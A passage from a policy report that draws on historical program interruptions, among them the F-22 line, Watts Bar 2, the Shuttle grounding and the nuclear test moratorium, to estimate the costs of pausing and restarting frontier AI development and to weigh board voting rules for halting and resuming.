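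Most of the delay therefore came from fixing the shuttle rather than recovering lost ability. In July 1986 NASA was aiming for a launch in early 1988, so the return to flight came more than six months late, a modest delay compared with Watts Bar 2. The cost of the interruption is hard to isolate because NASA was paying for safety improvements it needed anyway. Congress also paid for a replacement shuttle, Endeavour, built partly from existing spare structural sections.

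NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985 and never again reached that number in a year. It flew two in 1988, five in 1989 and eight in 1992. Because NASA chose a more cautious schedule, the lower number is weak evidence of whether its staff had forgotten how to prepare a launch.

Some losses were permanent. In August 1986 President Reagan ended most commercial satellite launches on the shuttle, and much of that business went to other rockets, including Europe's Ariane. The Air Force moved its own satellites to expendable rockets and closed a nearly finished shuttle launch site in California. These decisions were partly due to the shuttle's danger and cost, but the long wait also left customers little choice but to use other rockets.

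Hardware can also deteriorate during a delay. NASA planned to launch the Galileo probe to Jupiter in May 1986 but did not launch it until October 1989. In 1991, its main antenna failed to open fully. Engineers suspected that lubricant had worn away during storage and repeated truck journeys across the country, some of which the delay had made necessary. They could not repair the antenna, but the probe still carried out most of its scientific work through a smaller one.

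### Britain's Astute submarines

An organization can lose the ability to design new products while it is still building old ones. Britain designed its Vanguard missile submarines in the 1980s, and the shipyard at Barrow-in-Furness kept building them through the 1990s. The Ministry of Defence did not sign a contract for the next class, the Astute attack submarines, until March 1997. By then the yard had gone about a decade without a major new submarine design and was shedding most of its workforce.

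The project soon ran into trouble, and in 2003 the ministry and the contractor, BAE Systems, renegotiated the contract and both put in more money. BAE also brought in experienced designers and managers from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. By August 2009 the program was 57 months late, and the first three submarines were £1.35 billion, or 53 percent, over budget. The first, HMS Astute, joined the navy in 2010.

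The gap in design work was only one cause of the overrun. The yard was using unfamiliar 3D design software, and the ministry had handed more responsibility to the contractor while cutting its own technical staff. Experienced designers might have handled these changes better, so the causes are hard to separate. The first submarine of a new class can also run late without any gap, so the whole overrun is too high an estimate of the restart cost.

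Britain could at least borrow expertise from the United States, an ally that had kept designing submarines. Without help from Electric Boat, the American submarine builder, the designers at Barrow would have had to relearn much of their craft by making mistakes.

### Comparing the five programs

| Program | Interruption | What survived | Restart cost or delay | Main cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
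| F-22, RAND's shorter gap | 9 to 18 months | Tools, most facilities and about a third of the staff | Estimated at $127 million, plus $3 billion more to build 75 aircraft | Lost learning |
| F-22, Air Force study | More than four years | About 95% of the tools | Estimated at $9.87 billion, never spent | Obsolete subsystems |
| Yucca Mountain hearings | From 2010, never resumed | Documents, data and some staff in other jobs | NRC's costs alone estimated at $330 million over up to five years, including unfinished work | Scattered teams and lack of political support |
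| Watts Bar 2 | 22 years | The unfinished reactor and its permit | $4.7 billion and nine years to finish, against a plan of $2.49 billion and five years | Poor knowledge of the work remaining |
| Space Shuttle | 32 months | Most staff, three shuttles and the main launch site | At least six months later than planned, with no separate cost | Booster redesign |
| Astute submarines | About a decade without a major new design | The shipyard and part of its workforce | 57 months late and £1.35 billion over budget | Lost design experience, new software and weaker oversight |

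Programs that are interrupted for longer do not always cost more to restart. Watts Bar 2 stood idle for much longer than the F-22 line, but TVA finished the reactor for about half of what the Air Force expected to spend before building any planes. The programs differ too much in size and purpose to be used to estimate how restart costs vary with the length of an interruption.

The sample also leans toward difficult restarts, because people rarely commission audits of restarts that go smoothly. North American car factories closed for about two months in the spring of 2020 and were back near their usual output by that summer, but few people studied how they did it. If 90 out of 100 interruptions raise costs by 2 percent and the other ten raise them by 50 percent, the average increase is about 7 percent. But if auditors write about all ten of the expensive cases and only three of the others,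 the average in their reports is about 39 percent.

A list of completed restarts leaves out programs that looked too expensive to restart. The final cost of restarting them is never known, but they may have suffered the greatest losses. TVA, for example, had also deferred a nuclear plant at Bellefonte in Alabama. In 2012 it planned to finish a reactor there after Watts Bar 2, but by 2016 it was selling the site.

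### What carries over to AI

Yucca Mountain resembles an AI program in that the lost ability belonged mainly to people who analyzed data and built models. DOE had unusually complete records, but newcomers would still have needed about twice as long as the original experts. AI developers should expect something similar if they keep their code and logs but lose the people who wrote them. The ratio may not apply, since a witness must defend old work under questioning, while an AI engineer can often run the old code and see what happens.

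As with Watts Bar 2, a developer that reopens after a year or more will need to check its clusters, software and data before it can say how long a restart will take. A saved checkpoint may load perfectly even though the surrounding system no longer works. These checks should be much easier than inspecting a half-built reactor, because engineers can test a cluster within days by running a small job on it.

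Obsolete equipment is probably a smaller problem for AI than it was for the F-22. A new radar has to fit inside an old aircraft, so engineers must redesign the radar and prove that the combination is safe. AI developers, by contrast, regularly move their software to new chips, which are usually better. A developer returning after two years will have more work than one that upgraded along the way, but it can buy current chips without reviving an old production line.

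Whether suppliers survive a pause depends on how many AI developers stop. If only one stops, chipmakers and data center builders can keep selling to its rivals, so they will still be there when it returns. If every developer stops for years, suppliers may close production lines or move their engineers to other products. The welding plant that made F-22 parts faced a similar risk because it had no other customer.

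AI developers store more of what they learn in code than aircraft makers do, so RAND's figure of a 21 percent increase in the price of an F-22 after a short production gap is not a forecast for AI. Still, a small loss of efficiency could cost more than hiring and setting up equipment. If Anthropic needed 21 percent more compute for training, research and internal use after a pause, it would spend about $1.2 billion more every six months, at its early 2026 spending rate, until its staff regained their skill.

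A developer starting its next model after a long pause would resemble the Astute designers more than the F-22 assembly workers, because its staff would have to make new design choices rather than copy the old model. They would be doing this after years without practice, possibly with unfamiliar tools. Like BAE, the developer could hire help from companies that had kept working, but only if there were any and their people were willing to move.

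The Shuttle is the most encouraging comparison because its grounding, like an AI pause, was meant to be temporary. NASA's staff knew that the Shuttle would fly again, and fixing the booster gave many of them work that used their existing skills. Safety research during a pause could do the same for AI engineers. By contrast, the F-22 and Yucca Mountain closures and the Super Collider's cancellation were meant to be permanent.

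None of these programs had a rival about to finish the same product and gain a lasting advantage from it. The Air Force would get the same F-22s a few years late, and TVA's reactor supplied electricity despite opening four years late. A frontier AI developer could restart for a modest sum and still lose its customers or its lead. The Shuttle came closest to that kind of loss when satellite launches went to Ariane, and no estimate of the cost of returning to flight would include those lost launches.

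## Keeping a paused program ready to restart

An organization that expects to resume its program can reduce the cost of restarting by staying on standby, which means it keeps paying for staff, equipment and contracts during the pause so that work can resume quickly. Like insurance, standby is a waste of money if the organization never needs it.

Suppose standby costs $s$ a month during a pause of $t$ months, and the program has a probability $r$ of restarting. If standby saves $R$ dollars at the restart and brings it forward by $d$ months, each worth $V$, it is worth buying when

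$$r(R + Vd) > st$$

A developer that spends $20 million a month on standby for a year, and puts the chance of a restart at 80 percent, breaks even if standby saves it $300 million when the program restarts. If each month of delay costs it $100 million, restarting three months sooner saves that much. With a 20 percent chance of a restart, standby would need to save $1.2 billion. Managers who doubt that a program will reopen therefore have little reason to pay for standby, just when staff are most inclined to leave.

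### What a developer can buy

Retention pay reduces departures. The engineer in the earlier example expected $1.5 million from staying and had an offer of $1.7 million, so a bonus of slightly more than $200,000 would have kept her. For 200 engineers in her position, that comes to about $40 million, which equals 17 days of depreciation on 100,000 chips. A bonus due when work resumes is worth little to someone who doubts that it will resume, while a bonus with a fixed date may lead many people to leave the day after. Pay also doesn't prevent skills from fading, which the ambulance study suggests happens even when nobody leaves.

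Moving capability researchers to safety work keeps some of their skills in use without adding to salary costs. Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it postponed training its next-generation model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams. The company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The first group moved indefinitely, which helps safety work but may slow a restart if their new managers won't release them. A pretraining engineer who spends a year testing safeguards also gets no practice at launching a large run.

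Continuing to serve customers brings in revenue and keeps the inference engineers and their machines working, but it becomes less effective in a long pause. More than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Customers would still need a model, so most of that revenue would remain after six months without a new release. But the figure shows how readily they switch to a better model, and rivals would soon offer one if only one developer paused. A developer also can't rely on this income if the model its customers use is the reason for the pause.

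Files are cheap to keep. At $20 per terabyte a month, storing 100 saved model states of ten terabytes each would cost $240,000 a year. Keeping 20 people who understand the files might cost $20 million a year, and they would also need a small cluster to run the old code and update it as other software changes. Saved weights are a target for thieves, so security can conflict with readiness. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic said it would delete a model's weights if it could not protect them adequately even with interim measures. It expected to need this rarely, but a developer would have to train a deleted model again.

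A supplier contract that allows suspension reduces the bills that continue during a pause, but Anthropic has mostly signed contracts that don't allow it. Suppose a developer rents chips for $100 million a month and can buy the right to suspend payment for six months by paying an illustrative 3 percent more rent. The right costs $36 million a year and saves up to $600 million, so it is worth buying if the chance of a six-month pause in any year is above 6 percent. A supplier would charge more if it had borrowed against the contract, and might refuse if it expected all its customers to pause at once.

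A reserve fund covers whatever the contracts don't. Take a developer with fixed bills of $3 billion a month and revenue that matched them before the pause but falls by 5 percent each month. It would need about $2.9 billion to last six months, $9.8 billion to last a year and $32 billion to last two. If cash earns 4 percent and investors want 15, holding a $9.8 billion reserve costs them about $1.1 billion a year in lost returns. Managers can also spend the reserve on the next training run unless a contract or regulator restricts its use.

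Rehearsals show whether the other measures work. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised exercises for incidents that included pausing training, though practicing a stop doesn't show whether a team can start again. A better test would be to give a saved state and its documentation to engineers who did not build the system, and time how long they take to resume the run. This would expose missing instructions and broken software but could not reproduce a year of resignations and lost practice. If the drill stopped 100,000 chips for a day, it would waste about $2.4 million in depreciation.

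### Readiness to resume nuclear tests

The United States found in 1961 that restarting nuclear testing was hard without preparation. It had stopped testing on October 31, 1958, on the understanding that the Soviet Union would also stop. During the moratorium Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, reported that the Nevada test site had holes ready for explosions of up to about one kiloton, but that some cables and winches were unavailable or on order with long delivery times. In May 1961 the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for the tests, expected to need about ten weeks' notice for the first explosion on its list and up to a year for others.

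The Soviet Union announced on August 31, 1961, that it would resume testing, and it set off a bomb the next day. The United States followed two weeks later. Using the Nevada site allowed a quick start but limited the United States to low-yield tests, mostly underground, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference website. American atmospheric tests over the Pacific did not begin until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet tests resumed.

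Time's *The Atom* complained that keeping to the moratorium had penalized the United States while the Soviet Union prepared. It also reported that American laboratories had developed some 30 weapons since 1958 and were anxious to test them. The laboratories had evidently kept their ability to design weapons, but the country was much less ready to test them at full scale. An official forecast published by the State Department had predicted that the laboratories would decline at a rate that depended on how long the suspension lasted and whether their staff thought it was permanent.

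The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its approval in Washington depended on several safeguards set out by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, including maintaining the facilities and resources needed to resume the banned tests. The Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department kept contractors, Pacific facilities and instrumented aircraft on standby, and held joint exercises.

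Within a dozen years they had cut contractor support for this program by about half, flown the aircraft less, ended the joint exercises and put off buying equipment until somebody decided to test. Officials testified that the main effect would be a longer wait to carry out the first test and to complete a series. In 1977 the Joint Chiefs still judged support for readiness to be adequate. The United States never resumed testing in the atmosphere, so nobody knows whether the Joint Chiefs were right.

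The United States stopped underground tests as well in September 1992, and later governments set or planned for very different restart times:

| Date | Time from decision to test |
| --- | --- |
| 1993, presidential directive | Two to three years |
| 2003, goal set by Congress | 18 months |
| 2017, government plan | 6 to 10 months for a simple test, 24 to 36 months for a fully instrumented one |

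Congress spent roughly $20 million to $25 million a year on test readiness in the mid-2000s, and less afterwards. By 2017 the plan for a fully instrumented test was no faster than the 1993 directive had required. Since 1997 the laboratories have kept some staff in practice with underground experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and small training runs might do the same for AI engineers. But by 2020 an engineer who was 35 at the last test was 63, and Steeves (2020) still thought it necessary to ask whether the country was prepared to test, as its own rules required.

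A paused AI program could lose its readiness in the same way. Exercises and spare equipment are easy to cut because cutting them causes no visible failure, and the official restart time can stay unchanged long after the people who could meet it have retired.

### Seedcorn

Britain preserved its maritime patrol skills while it had no suitable aircraft of its own. In 2010 the government retired its Nimrod patrol planes, which hunted submarines and helped with rescues at sea, and cancelled their replacement. The National Audit Office (2011) put total spending on the cancelled aircraft at £3.4 billion. The Ministry of Defence then lent former Nimrod crews to allied forces in a scheme called Seedcorn.

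In 2012, Seedcorn was to place 33 people with patrol units in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States at a cost of £3.2 million, or about £97,000 each, FlightGlobal reported. A later official estimate, reported by the UK Defence Journal, was £2.4 million a year over five years, including salaries and allowances. At those rates, Seedcorn would have cost between £19 million and £26 million from 2012 to 2019, less than 1 percent of what the government had spent on the cancelled aircraft. The full cost of the training was higher because the allies supplied the planes.

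The ministry had no funded plan to buy patrol aircraft and made no promise about when Britain would have them again. It kept Seedcorn in case it changed its mind. A parliamentary committee and people in the industry doubted that the arrangement could last, but it lasted long enough to be useful. In 2015 the government decided to buy nine American P-8 patrol aircraft. Some of the Seedcorn crews had been flying P-8s, and those crews provided much of the early experience for the new British force.

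The first P-8 did not reach Britain until 2020, so the country still went a decade without its own patrol aircraft and relied partly on allies to watch its waters. Seedcorn shortened the time needed to train crews but did not speed up the purchase of the planes.

The scheme worked because Britain had allies that kept flying and were willing to return its people. A government AI project could lend engineers to an allied country's laboratory on similar terms. A company that paused alone would have to lend them to a competitor, which would gain their help and might hire them. If every developer paused, the engineers would have nowhere to practice their work.

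### Promises to be able to afford a pause

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training." During a pause, it would put security and other safeguards in place while its partners kept access to existing models. It also promised to document and test its procedures for pausing. It did not say how much money it would set aside or how long a pause it planned to fund, so outsiders could not have checked whether it kept the financial promise.

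In *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) said it was important that other companies also plan for the need to pause. No other leading developer appears to have published a similar financial commitment.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 no longer commits the company to arrange its finances for a pause or lists pause exercises among its governance measures. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* mentions a further update in August, so the wording may have changed since.

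In the July policy, Anthropic commits to delaying its work if it has a clear lead, or if its competitors can make strong safety arguments for highly capable models and it can't yet match those arguments. Otherwise it "would strongly consider pausing." Anthropic would still need money for a delay, because either kind could cost as much as the pause it planned for in 2023.

A voluntary promise of this kind is also easy to withdraw. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on and made future coordination harder. Money that a company could spend only during a pause would be more convincing than a promise in a policy.

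Yet Anthropic delayed its next model that November without any such promise. It had just raised more than $100 billion, so it could easily afford a six-week delay. According to Nolan, its shares rose about 7 percent after the announcement, which suggests that investors did not mind. However, rumors about an encryption breakthrough had circulated over the weekend and may have affected the price.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but says the company would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely (Amodei, 2026). He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to help build the next one, and Anthropic plans to try a 14-day version. Regular waits could also serve as practice for pausing and restarting, since staff would have to work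 without their newest model and then bring it back into use.

### Does readiness undermine a pause?

A program that can restart in a week is easier to restart for bad reasons, because its managers face less delay and expense if they give in to commercial or political pressure. Staff kept on standby may lobby to get their old work back. Rivals may also read the preparations as a sign that the pause is about to end. To outsiders, a cluster that a developer keeps ready for an agreed restart looks much like one it is preparing for a secret training run.

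The nuclear moratorium gives this objection some support. The Soviet Union could test the day after announcing it would resume only because it had prepared while the moratorium was in force. But the American lack of preparation did not keep the moratorium in place. Pressure on both sides to resume testing ended it (Burr and Montford 2003).

The 1963 treaty is better evidence in favor of staying ready to restart. American military leaders and senators accepted the ban partly because the United States would be able to resume testing, and the country kept to the ban while paying to maintain that ability. According to Steeves, President Clinton later attached similar conditions to his support for a complete test ban. The comparison with an AI pause is imperfect because the 1963 treaty allowed underground tests, which gave both sides less reason to break it.

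Readiness can make an AI pause more likely in the same way. Suppose a halt would avert a loss of 100, and keeping the program on standby reduces the loss from a needless halt from 10 to 2. By the formula given earlier, the minimum probability of danger that justifies halting falls from about 9 percent to 2 percent, so a board should act on much weaker warnings.

Whether this produces more restraint overall depends on how much sooner the pauses end. Suppose a developer without standby pauses in 20 percent of dangerous situations, for 12 months each time, an average of 2.4 months per situation. If standby raises the share to 50 percent but shortens each pause to eight months, the average rises to four months. If it shortens each pause to four months, the average falls to two months, and the objection is correct.

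Some standby measures should make pauses last longer. A reserve fund or a contract that the developer can suspend relieves the financial pressure to resume before safeguards are ready. Keeping clusters fully staffed with the next run already loaded gives managers more temptation to resume and rivals more reason to worry. A developer that wanted to reassure others could keep its money, records and staff but leave the last steps of a restart undone, so that resuming would take several weeks and inspectors would have time to notice. This delay has a drawback under an agreement between rivals. In Gan's model, a leader that needs a month or two to restart is less able to deter cheating.

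## What restart costs mean for the vote to pause

Standby makes a restart cheaper but not free, so a board risks a lasting loss whether or not it votes to pause. Economists have studied similar choices about forests, factories and pollution since the 1970s, and their results help show how much support a pause should need.

### The value of keeping a choice open

An early treatment is by Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates their model. A landowner can clear a forest now or leave the decision until later. Clearing is irreversible, but an owner who waits will learn what the forest is worth before deciding. The gain from deciding with that knowledge is the option value:

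$$E[\max(B_0, B_1)] - \max(E[B_0], E[B_1])$$

Here $B_0$ is the later benefit if the forest is still standing, $B_1$ is the later benefit if the land is clear, and $E$ is the average over everything the owner might learn. The result is never negative.

Suppose the cleared land will be worth 100, while the forest will be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability. The forest is worth 110 on average. An owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which yields 150 on average, so the option value is 40. Clearing now makes sense only if it brings at least 50 in extra early income, whereas comparing the averages alone would give a minimum of 10.

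An unreleased AI model is like the standing forest, so this reasoning supports requiring more votes to release a model than to hold it back. But Fisher points out that waiting has value only because the owner learns something, and the board may learn nothing from a pause that stops safety research along with training. A forum post, *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, adds that delay can mean missing an important opportunity.

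The landowner can also clear the forest later at no extra cost, whereas a paused program has a restart cost. If clearing later costs an extra 30, the option value falls from 40 to 25, and at an extra 80 it falls to zero. A high restart cost therefore weakens the case for pausing to learn more, even if the pause would reveal a lot.

There is little evidence on how large option values are in practice. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues, which found that uncertainty justified keeping more forest but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. The same may be true of AI boards, since their members probably disagree more about the likelihood and scale of a catastrophe than about the value of waiting.

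### Why closed firms stay closed

Firms often operate at a loss for long periods and wait for prices to rise well above costs before investing. Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, explains both habits by the value of waiting when conditions are uncertain. Hysteresis means an effect persists after its cause has gone.

Suppose a factory is losing $1 million a month. There is an even chance that demand will recover in six months, in which case the factory would earn $30 million in total. Reopening it after a closure would cost $24 million. If the owner keeps it open, the expected gain is $9 million, which is $15 million in expected earnings minus $6 million in losses. If the owner closes it and reopens only after a recovery, the expected gain is $3 million, so staying open is better.

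Now suppose the owner closed the factory anyway, and the recovery turns out to be worth only $20 million. The owner would have earned that money by keeping the factory open, but won't reopen it now because doing so would cost $24 million.

An AI developer with high restart costs will be slow to pause, which is dangerous because other people would bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. Once it has paused, it may not resume even when conditions are as good as they were before the pause.

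### Lasting losses on both sides

Pollution policy is a closer match for an AI pause, because both action and inaction can have lasting effects. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, considers a government that can order firms to cut emissions. The firms can't recover what they spend on new equipment, which is a reason to wait for better information. But pollution that builds up in the meantime may do permanent damage, which is a reason to act early.

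In his main model, the harm done by each unit of pollution changes unpredictably over time. An ordinary cost-benefit calculation gives a level of harm at which the government should act. Because the spending is irreversible, Pindyck multiplies that level by $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$. If there is no expected trend in the harm,

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4} + \frac{2r}{\sigma^2}}$$

where $r$ is the discount rate and $\sigma$ measures how much the harm varies from year to year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, the multiplier is 1.4 when $\sigma$ is 10 percent, 2 when it is 20 percent and 3.7 when it is 40 percent. The more uncertain the future, the stronger the evidence the government should wait for.

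Permanent damage has the opposite effect. In another of his examples, where the amount of pollution varies unpredictably, the government should act once pollution reaches 13 million tons if 2 percent of it disappears each year, but at 6.7 million tons if none ever does.

Like the firms' spending on equipment, restart costs raise the threshold for acting, so a board should stop only at a higher level of danger. The multipliers would exaggerate this effect for AI, however. Pindyck assumes that none of the policy's costs can be recovered, which he admits may be extreme, but a developer can avoid most of them by keeping its pause short. A short wait also adds only a little pollution in his models, while a single release of a model's weights could do all its damage at once.

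The economist Charles Sims writes that unrecoverable costs and political inflexibility often affect the best policy more than irreversible environmental damage does. Political inflexibility is a risk for an AI pause too, if Barnett is right that a temporary pause could become a ban. But Sims's comparison comes from environmental problems, and it may not hold if AI could cause human extinction.

### A rule for deciding whether to pause

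A board can put both kinds of loss into one calculation. Pausing is worthwhile when

$$p\,a\,L > ct + R + nV$$

The left side is the expected harm that the pause averts, which is the probability of a catastrophe $p$ times the share of that danger the pause removes $a$ times the size of the loss $L$. The right side is the monthly cost $c$ times the length of the pause $t$, plus the restart cost $R$, plus the chance $n$ that the program never resumes times the program's value $V$. The formula at the start of the report included the cost of a halt only when the halt turned out to be needless, but a developer incurs these costs even if the danger was real.

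Take a 5 percent chance of a loss of 1,000, an expected loss of 50. The other numbers are invented too:

| | Six-month pause | Twelve-month pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly costs | 6 | 12 |
| Restart cost | 4 | 10 |
| Chance of never resuming, times a program value of 200 | 5% × 200 = 10 | 10% × 200 = 20 |
| Total cost | 20 | 42 |
| Share of the danger the pause must remove | 40% | 84% |

If six months of work removes half the danger, the pause averts 25 of expected harm at a cost of 20, so it is worthwhile. A board that counted only the monthly costs would pause for any danger above 1.2 percent. Including the other two costs raises that threshold to 4 percent.

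The twelve-month pause must remove more than 84 percent of the danger to be better than no pause. But the board could also choose the six-month pause, which leaves it better off by 5 than no pause. To be better than the six-month pause, the twelve-month pause must remove more than 94 percent of the danger. A board that compares a long pause only with no pause may therefore pause for too long.

A far larger harm would outweigh these costs. If the loss is 100,000 instead of 1,000, removing half the danger averts an expected loss of 2,500, and even the twelve-month pause is justified if it removes 0.84 percent of the danger. Under one policy in Gan's scenario, the risk of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. Most people who believed these numbers would accept that trade.

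But a loss this large also changes the reason for stopping. After the six-month pause, there is still a 2.5 percent chance of losing 100,000. That is an expected loss of 2,500 from a program worth 200, so the board shouldn't resume until that chance falls below 0.2 percent. Someone who accepts these numbers has a good case for a halt of any length, and the ease of restarting adds little to it.

A large loss also makes the effect on rivals more important than the cost of the pause. Suppose the pause cuts the danger from the developer's own program by 2.5 percentage points but raises the danger from a less careful rival by 3 points. The pause then does a net harm of 500, even if restarting costs nothing. If it raises the rival's danger by only 1 point, the pause is worth 1,500.

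The benefits of AI may also be very large. Carlsmith estimates that about 0.75 percent of people die each year, and that civilization faces a 0.1 percent annual risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. If safe superintelligence ended both risks, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects safety research to keep cutting the risk by that much annually for years, though perhaps not for decades.

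That estimate applies to an idealized world in which people can lift a pause without side effects. If a one-year pause instead has a 5 percent chance of lasting a century, its expected risk rises by about 0.5 points, because the background risk of catastrophe over a century is almost 10 percent. For civilization as a whole, the reduction needed to justify the pause is still modest, but it grows nearly sixfold, from 0.1 to about 0.6 points.

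### Pausing together

Restart costs also make it harder for rivals to pause together. Carlsmith imagines two countries racing to build superintelligence. One country puts the risk of extinction at 50 percent if it finishes first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. That country does best to slow down if its rival will do the same, and to rush otherwise.

A country that slows down while its rival rushes also has to pay to restart, or live with having lost. Call that extra loss $x$, measured in percentage points of extinction risk. If the country ignores any other benefit of winning and assumes that rushing would put it first, it should slow down when the probability that its rival will do so is greater than

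$$\frac{10 + x}{50 + x}$$

A country that would lose less by restarting can pause with less confidence that its rival will slow down too. If restarting adds no extra loss, a 20 percent chance is enough. The chance must be 33 percent if the extra loss is 10 points, and 50 percent if it is 30 points.

### How a voting rule can make a pause permanent

Suppose a nine-member board governs a joint AI project and needs three votes to stop work but six to resume it. Four members can then keep the project stopped indefinitely, even if the other five want to restart. If the three members who called the pause don't change their minds, all six others must agree to end it.

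Hastings-Woodhouse's low bar for halts and her supermajority requirement for potentially irreversible decisions, such as resuming training, are each sensible. But together they could leave a majority unable to restart the project, even if no one meant to make pauses permanent.

In a joint project, some members may also come to prefer the pause for reasons unrelated to safety. For example, a government that has started its own program would benefit if the joint one stayed paused. Whether it could use the kill switches in Forethought's plan to prolong the pause would depend on who could switch the data centers back on.

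A rule for resuming that is meant to encourage caution could lead to fewer pauses, because it also affects whether members vote to pause at all. In the six-month example, if the rule raises the chance of never resuming from 5 to 15 percent, the cost of the pause rises from 20 to 40. The pause averts a loss of only 25, so members who would have supported it should now vote against it.

The number of votes required to pause affects how often the board pauses needlessly and how often it fails to pause when the danger is real. Suppose each member independently has a 10 percent chance of seeing danger where there is none and a 50 percent chance of recognizing a real danger.

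| Votes needed to stop | Chance of a needless pause in a year of monthly votes | Chance that a real danger leads to a pause at the first vote |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | 48% | 91% |
| Five | 1% | 50% |
| Six | 0.1% | 25% |

If there is a 5 percent chance of real danger, and that danger would strike before a second vote, the three-vote rule prevents about 10 more units of expected harm than the five-vote rule. The three-vote rule also causes more needless pauses. If each needless pause lasts six months and does 20 units of harm, the extra pauses do about 9 units of harm a year, and the three-vote rule is barely worthwhile. If each ends after a month and does 2.5 units of harm, the extra pauses do about 1 unit a year. A low bar for stopping is therefore much easier to defend when the board can quickly correct a mistaken pause.

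These figures probably overstate both the number of needless pauses and how much a lower bar helps the board catch a real danger, because the members would see the same evidence and often make the same mistakes.

### Ways to end a pause

A board can let a pause lapse unless members renew it, so that those who want to stay paused have to gather votes, rather than those who want to restart. Suppose three votes stop work for 30 days and five are needed to extend the pause. Four members can then no longer keep the project closed past 30 days. The board also needs a rule against calling a new pause on the same evidence, or three members could call one every month.

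The obvious danger is that a pause lapses before anyone has fixed the problem. How likely this is depends on what members learn during the pause, just as the value of waiting depended on learning in the forest example. If a month of study raises each member's chance of recognizing a real danger from 50 to 80 percent, at least five of the nine would vote to renew 98 percent of the time. If they learn nothing, the chance of renewal is 50 percent.

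Another option is to require more votes for longer pauses, because they cost more. Three votes might stop work for a month, five for up to six months and six for anything longer. If a pause removes half the danger, a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe justifies a one-month pause that costs 2.5. A six-month pause needs a 4 percent chance and a twelve-month pause needs 8.4 percent.

A board can also decide in advance what would end the pause, such as an outside assessor confirming that engineers have fixed a particular fault, so that members who refuse to vote for a restart can't block it. Carlsmith thinks that proposals without a serious plan for approving further work are less likely to win support. He warns against demanding formal proof of safety, because the harms of delay continue while everyone waits for the proof. He would also let the standard for approval change if less careful projects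 were catching up.

| Rule for a nine-member board | What keeps the pause going | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six votes to resume | Four members opposed to resuming | A minority can make the pause permanent |
| Lapses after 30 days | Five votes to renew | Work may resume before the danger has passed |
| More votes for longer pauses | Five votes after a month, six after six months | A minority that is right about a lasting danger loses |
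| Condition set in advance | An unmet condition | The condition may be impossible to meet or miss a new danger |

A condition set in advance can conflict with a deadline. The AI Futures Project suggests capping the existential risk from each company at about 1 percent a month. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would pose 57 times the risk that a similar cap allows. At the rate of progress he assumes, a developer that put all its compute into safety would need at least 17 months to reduce the risk to the cap.

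Gan also assumes that a rival might catch up if development takes more than 30 months. If safety research were half as productive as he assumes, development would take at least 34 months, and the developer would have to break either the cap or the deadline. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so a board that promises to keep both should say in advance which one it will give up.

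### Where to set the bar

The case for keeping halts easy is strongest if the potential loss is enormous. With a loss of 100,000, a 0.04 percent chance of catastrophe would justify the six-month pause, and few boards could reliably get a majority to act on such slight evidence. Members may also play down bad news, as Hastings-Woodhouse fears. Supporters of easy halts can accept the objection about permanent pauses and let a simple majority restart the program, because the thresholds for stopping and resuming can be set separately.

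Some supporters of an early pause add that stopping once makes it easier to stop again, because the first pause makes people work out the procedures and shows the public that stopping is possible. They don't want the first attempt to come in an emergency. Skeptics reply that a pause that later looks needless could make the next one harder. Covid-19 lockdowns, for example, gave governments experience but also created opposition to future restrictions.

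OpenAI's record only weakly supports the claim about practice. Its September pause covered more of its work than the August one, and OpenAI restarted within 11 days. But the September incident might have forced a pause even if OpenAI had never paused before. Even if practice helps, it is a better argument for short pauses than for long ones, since a developer can rehearse the same procedures in a week at much lower cost.

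Supporters of equal majorities can argue that members already take the size of the harm into account when they vote. A member who fears a huge loss will vote to stop on slight evidence, so lowering the number of votes needed to stop counts the same concern twice. Requiring extra votes for a long pause likewise counts restart costs twice. Under a three-vote rule, the third most worried member also decides the outcome, and that member is likely to be too worried if the members' estimates are unbiased but imprecise.

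This argument holds only if members weigh everyone's losses fairly. A company's directors would bear much of the loss from a pause but only a small part of the harm from a global catastrophe. They may therefore vote to continue when the public would want them to stop, and a lower bar for halts would help correct this. An independent regulator needs less of that correction.

The voting rule that best fits the restart costs makes short pauses easy to approve and long ones harder. A pause of a few weeks loses little and gives everyone time to examine the evidence, while most of the lasting losses come from longer pauses. Hastings-Woodhouse's tiered approvals and MIRI's 30-day limit on emergency changes already follow this pattern.

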